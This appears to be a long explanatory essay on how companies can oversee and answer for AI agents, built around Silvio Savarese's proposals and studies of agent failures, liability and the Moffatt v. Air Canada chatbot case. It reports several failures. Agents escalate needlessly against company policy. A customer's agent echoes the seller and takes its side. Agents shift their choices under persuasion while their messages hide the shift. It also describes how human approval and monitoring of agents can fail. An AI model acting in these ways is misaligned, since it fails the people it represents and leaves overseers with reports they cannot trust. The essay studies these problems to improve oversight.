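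Agents can also ask for help when they do not need it. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models on the same customer-service cases with different kinds of simulated customer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 95% of conversations with self-doubting customers but only 72% with customers who asked for reasons, partly because such requests can prompt needless escalation. In one case, 17 of the 20 models correctly reinstated a customer's service but then transferred the customer to a manager, although company policy required them to close the case. Such a transfer takes up the customer's and the manager's time with a problem the agent has already fixed.

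### When agents deal with other agents

Savarese's team has studied agents that face a missing fact, an uncertain prediction or a warning sign, and also agents that go wrong because of what another agent tells them.

*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), which Savarese co-authored, measured how common the echoing in his shoe example is. A customer's agent and a seller's agent, each with private goals and tools, negotiated over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. A smaller part of the study covered medical advice. The team ran more than 2,500 conversations and had another model, GPT-4o, look for agents that had taken on their counterpart's identity. In a sample of 150 conversations, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 91% of the time.

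The rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model and the setting. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, possibly because models learn mostly to speak for businesses. Echoing usually began after seven or more turns. Models that reason before answering still echoed in about 33% of conversations, compared with 38% for those that do not, and more reasoning made no difference. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be lower.

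Standard measures of success would miss the problem. About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, and the researchers looked for echoing only among these. A customer's agent that has started speaking for the hotel can still book a room, but on worse terms for the customer. The agent would treat the task as a success and have no reason to escalate it.

Instructing agents to represent only their own side reduced echoing but did not eliminate it. Targeted use of structured responses, instead of free conversation alone, cut the rate to 9%. This gives some support to the standard message formats Savarese proposes for negotiations between companies, although even a 9% rate would mean many bad deals for a business that makes thousands.

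The December 2026 article by Venkit and colleagues, including Savarese, reports a related problem with persuasion. In 4,400 simulations, one or two agents tried to change the views of the others in a small social network. Agents explicitly acknowledged changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of their messages, although, according to the article, internal probes showed that their "underlying choices had shifted".

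The underlying paper, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Salesforce AI Research. The researchers placed agents in networks of 18 to 42 members and had them post, comment and share for ten rounds. After each round, they asked every agent for its position on a policy statement, with seven answer options, and converted the model's probabilities for those options into a score from 0 to 1. With a single persuader, 53% of the GPT-4o agents moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader's position and ended up on its side.

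The paper's findings are more qualified than the article's account of them. Only 0.18% of messages contained outright reversals, but another 12.4% showed some softening of the agent's position, so the messages sometimes showed the shift. The study measured positions on policy statements and did not test purchases or contracts. It used four older models from the GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 families. It shows that an agent's answers can change without its messages making this clear, but not how often this would lead a shopping agent to buy the wrong product.

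In another Salesforce experiment described in the article, a seller's agent tried to persuade a buyer's agent to switch from its preferred choice, for example from a BMW to a Tesla, across 450 scenarios. In sales scenarios, adding images made the persuasion about 17% more effective. In a separate test of car negotiations, sellers' agents that knew the buyer's priorities conceded preferred models, colours and interiors but moved the final price by less than $1,000. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%.

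### What the person at the end can see

An agent that does not detect that it has been swayed has no reason to ask for help. If a person is asked only for final approval, the other side may already have distorted the recommendation they see. In Venkit and colleagues' car-buying example, the assistant reports that a Tesla Model 3 "makes more sense than the sedan you wanted" and offers to put down the deposit. The buyer can refuse, but has not seen the three dealerships' sales pitches or any sign that they changed the assistant's choice.

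An employee who approves many such deals is even less likely to notice, since overloaded reviewers may stop reading what they approve. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that overloaded reviewers inside AI companies may instead hand the checking to more agents.

Savarese has two answers to this. His consequence threshold would send a major commitment to a person even if the agent noticed nothing wrong. That person would look at the deal, but the account they were given might still be distorted. In the article with Venkit and colleagues, he also proposes monitoring the information agents are exposed to and checking that their decisions still serve the company's goals. An approver could then see which claims the agent had received, and from whom.

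The persuasion study only partly supports such monitoring. When two persuaders competed, agents that saw more messages from one side tended to move towards it. With a single persuader, the number of messages an agent had seen barely predicted how far the agent moved. A buyer's agent may well talk to one seller at a time, so counting messages might reveal little. A text-only record would also omit the product images that made sellers more persuasive.

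A simpler check would be to compare the final deal with the user's original request. In Savarese's shoe example, even basic software could flag that the customer never got the refund. The car purchase is harder to check because software can verify the price, but someone still has to decide whether a Model 3 meets the buyer's request for "nothing flashy".

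## Who answers for an agent's mistakes?

If a person approves a bad deal because an agent gave them a distorted account of it, the company still has to decide who answers for the result. Savarese left this question open in Salesforce's *The Rise of Large Action Models* (2024), where he asked how people could scrutinise an agent's decisions after an outcome they disliked, and what accountability would look like with such automation. He was already sure that people should decide how, when and why to use agents. That makes someone responsible for deploying an agent, but it does not settle who answers when a sensible deployment goes wrong.

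### Five parts of an answer

Savarese gave a fuller answer in his January 2025 Salesforce essay *The Agentic AI Era*. He offered it as a starting point for executives who oversee the introduction of agents.

1. The company names who is accountable for each consequential decision an agent makes.
2. It monitors agents continuously, keeps audit trails and can intervene in real time, so that it catches bias, invented facts or missing information before they do damage.
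3. It defines in advance when and how people step in, which is the "human at the helm" idea.
4. It has a procedure for putting mistakes right. This includes reversing the technical action, telling customers, compensating for harm and preventing similar errors.
5. Companies work with regulators on new legal rules, because lawmakers did not design the current ones for software that makes business decisions.

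A company can do most of this alone as long as the mistake stays inside its own systems. Once it reaches another business, repairing it also depends on that business, and only lawmakers can supply the fifth part.

### The AI operations officer

Savarese suggested that companies might create "AI Operations Officers" to make the chain of responsibility clear. These officers would have the authority to oversee agents and would be responsible when problems arise. In Fortune, Savarese and Niles added "agent managers" with the same duties.

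Savarese does not explain at length why the person who sets an agent's limits should also answer for its mistakes, but an example shows the reason. Suppose a sales director decides how large a discount an agent may offer, and a compliance officer answers for the discounts. The director benefits from a loose limit, while the compliance officer takes the blame when it fails but cannot tighten it. If one person did both jobs, whoever loosened the limit would have to explain the consequences.

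For this to work, an officer would need the authority to lower a spending limit or switch off an agent without asking the department that profits from it. Savarese does not list such powers or say whom the officer would report to.

Salesforce already has something similar. According to Salesforce, Zachary Stauber leads a group that acts as the "AI Operations Team" for the agents on its customer help site. When Stauber needed to double the number of people evaluating the agents' answers, he recruited from the company's support engineers, who know the products well. Salesforce does not say whether Stauber answers for the agents' errors or can take the agents offline.

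### Records that could serve as evidence

An officer can explain a decision only if someone can reconstruct it. In his Salesforce essay *The A2A Semantic Layer*, Savarese proposes structured logs to make this possible. The logs build on "chain of thought", the step-by-step text that a language model can produce on the way to an answer, and add a record of the exchanges between the two agents. He wanted the resulting audit trails to withstand regulatory scrutiny and legal review.

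Savarese and Niles repeated the demand for legally robust records in 2026, saying each should show what the agent decided and how, what information and alternatives it considered, and when it escalated. They advise companies to build in this record-keeping from the start because adding it later is much harder.

Their "wriggling problem" is another reason to start early. Investigators can usually reproduce a mistake in ordinary software by rerunning it, but with an agent they need evidence from the original negotiation.

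A chain of thought is the model's own account, and agents can change their choices without their messages showing it. Ordinary software can record the messages an agent received, the limits in force and when a person gave approval, so these records are better evidence. In an earlier Salesforce article, Jayesh Govindarajan, a senior vice president, also wanted agents to report which data they had used. A person could then check the data directly.

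### An unwanted three-year contract

Savarese gives the example of an agent that commits its user to a three-year contract on terms the user would never accept. He asks who is accountable and replies, "Right now, nobody knows". He blames this on agents making thousands of small decisions that no one can inspect.

He gives no further details, so suppose that a company wants a software licence for one year, and its purchasing agent accepts three years in return for a lower monthly price. Under Savarese's scheme, a significant contract should have gone to a person first. Who is responsible depends on why that did not prevent the mistake:

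- If nobody set a limit on contract length, the AI operations officer who allowed the deployment should answer for it.
- If the software ignored a limit, the officer still answers within the company, but the company may have a complaint against its supplier.
- If an employee approved the deal, it matters whether the summary they read mentioned the three years.

The log would therefore need to record the agent's instructions and limits, when the longer term entered the negotiation, which alternatives the agent rejected, and exactly what the approver saw.

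The seller would care more about what the buyer's agent appeared to have permission to do. Savarese and Niles describe "Agent Cards", standard descriptions of an agent that include its authority to make commitments for the person or company it represents. If the buyer's card gave a one-year limit, the seller could hardly claim not to know about it. If the card gave no limit, the seller could argue more strongly that the contract is binding. Savarese does not say what legal weight a card should have.

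A technical rollback could cancel the order in the buyer's own system and stop scheduled payments, but it could not cancel the seller's rights under the contract or take back confidential information the agent had disclosed. The buyer would have to negotiate a way out, pay to leave, or challenge the contract. This is a good reason to have a person verify such a contract before it takes effect, and Savarese's logs are meant to make that check possible.

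The case is harder if the seller's agent also made a mistake, such as wrongly promising that the buyer could cancel after a year. The buyer's log would show that its agent relied on the promise, while the seller's log would show that the buyer's agent accepted written terms that gave no right to cancel. Both logs could be accurate, and each company would have reasons to keep its full log secret. Savarese proposes that two agents jointly ask for help when they are stuck, but these agents reached an agreement without detecting a problem.

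Niles recognises that several agents together can produce results that none of them was designed to produce, so he concludes that governance must cover the whole system of interactions. The Fortune article's model is the London Bankers' Clearing House of 1832, whose members stopped dealing with any bank that broke the rules. The threat of exclusion may deter repeat offenders, but it would not compensate a buyer after one honest mistake on each side.

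### Blame without control

Naming a responsible person could also make that person a scapegoat. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were sending cooling water to the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software was driving. Attention still turned quickly to the safety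 driver, who faced possible criminal charges.

Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but objects that they took the blame for a failure they only partly controlled.

Savarese's best reply is that his officer would have authority as well as responsibility. This works for an officer who sets an agent's limits and can stop it, but less well for an employee who approves dozens of contracts a day from summaries the agent wrote. Good logs could protect that employee by recording what information was available to them, but only if the company investigates its own design choices as carefully as the employee's approval.

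### Approval at machine speed

Savarese writes of organisations whose agents make "thousands of decisions per second". Even 1,000 per second comes to 86.4 million a day. If agents sent one decision in 100,000 to a person, and each review took five minutes, the company would need nine employees reviewing decisions for eight hours a day. At one in 10,000, it would need 90. The company might be tempted to hire fewer people and let them approve decisions faster.

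People may do this job badly even with enough time. Elish cites research that found that pilots generally become less aware as automation increases, that skills fade when machines take over, and that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency. These findings concern operators of machines, so they apply only by analogy to office workers who approve contracts. A closer parallel is Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve automatic lane changes by clicking the turn signal. The click would show that the driver had agreed to the lane change without showing whether they had checked the road.

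Savarese's thresholds are a partial answer. Most of the decisions he counts are probably tiny steps within a task, and only the consequential ones would go to a person. Forward Future also asked him whether people would spend their days checking agents' work. According to its paraphrase, he acknowledged the risk but wanted people to contribute judgment and feedback throughout the process. Reviewers would then understand more of what they were approving, but this would take more of their time.

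Others at Salesforce have gone further. Goldman has proposed "mindful friction", pausing the AI at critical points so that people have to engage. Salesforce's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires a person to make the final decision when an automated decision would have legal or similarly significant effects, and to consider factors beyond the AI's recommendation. The policy bans automated decision-making for payday lending even when a person makes the final decision.

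### Who is left to receive escalations

A company also needs enough experienced staff to take over from its agents. Mitchell (2025) reported in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said he had reduced the company's support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because he needed "less heads". AI agents and people were each handling about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical customer satisfaction. A former employee called Benioff's account a lie and said the AI was not ready.

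Salesforce told Fortune (2025) that it was receiving fewer support cases, no longer needed to actively fill vacant support engineer jobs, and had moved hundreds of employees to other work. It attributes the smaller team to "attrition and redeployment".

These figures do not show that too few people remain. If 9,000 employees had handled all three million conversations, they would have averaged about 333 each. With 5,000 employees handling half, the average is 300. But the remaining conversations are probably harder, since agents resolve routine ones most easily. Salesforce says its agents resolve 63% of customers' questions, which leaves more than a third that may need a person.

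Experienced support engineers can evaluate agents partly because they used to answer the same questions themselves. If a company stops replacing engineers who leave, fewer people will gain that experience, and the company could later have too few people able to evaluate its agents.

### The seller's share of responsibility

Savarese's scheme is mainly about the company that uses an agent and is vague about the responsibility of the company that sold it. Salesforce's contracts are much clearer and put most of the risk on the customer. Salesforce's *Einstein Platform Notices and License Information* (2026), which covers Agentforce, warns that AI output may be inaccurate or harmful and states that "Customer assumes all responsibility for such output".

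Salesforce's *Main Services Agreement* (2026) also limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid for the service in the 12 months before the first incident. Neither side owes the other for lost profits or indirect losses. Salesforce promises to defend customers against third-party lawsuits only when they concern intellectual property.

Suppose the company in the three-year example had paid Salesforce $200,000 over the past year, and the unwanted contract cost it $1.5 million. Even if the company proved that Salesforce's software was at fault, it could recover at most $200,000 under these terms, and it might get much less if the loss counted as indirect. A customer's order form overrides the standard agreement, so some may negotiate better protection.

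Customers should arguably be responsible for the instructions, data and limits they give an agent, but they do not control Salesforce's code or the underlying models. If authority and responsibility belong together, as Savarese argues for the AI operations officer, Salesforce should bear more of the loss when the parts it controls fail. Savarese does not respond to this argument directly in his writing, and the closest he comes is calling for new legal rules on accountability.

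### A chatbot before a tribunal

A company may still be liable to its own customers, whatever it agrees with its supplier. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel.

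Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a partial refund. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its website was accurate, whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

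Records mattered in this case, as Savarese would expect. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The case also shows why a company needs a procedure for repairing mistakes. Air Canada admitted the error in February 2023 and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the order to pay Moffatt came a year later.

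Savarese and Niles write that the legal frameworks for negotiations between agents do not exist. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal relied on negligent misrepresentation, an established type of claim, which suggests that existing law can handle some simpler cases. But a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and this one concerned a chatbot that gave a customer false information. The tribunal did not have to decide whether an agent could commit its owner to a contract, or how to divide a loss between two companies whose agents had both made mistakes. Savarese has not said how his new legal rules should settle either question.
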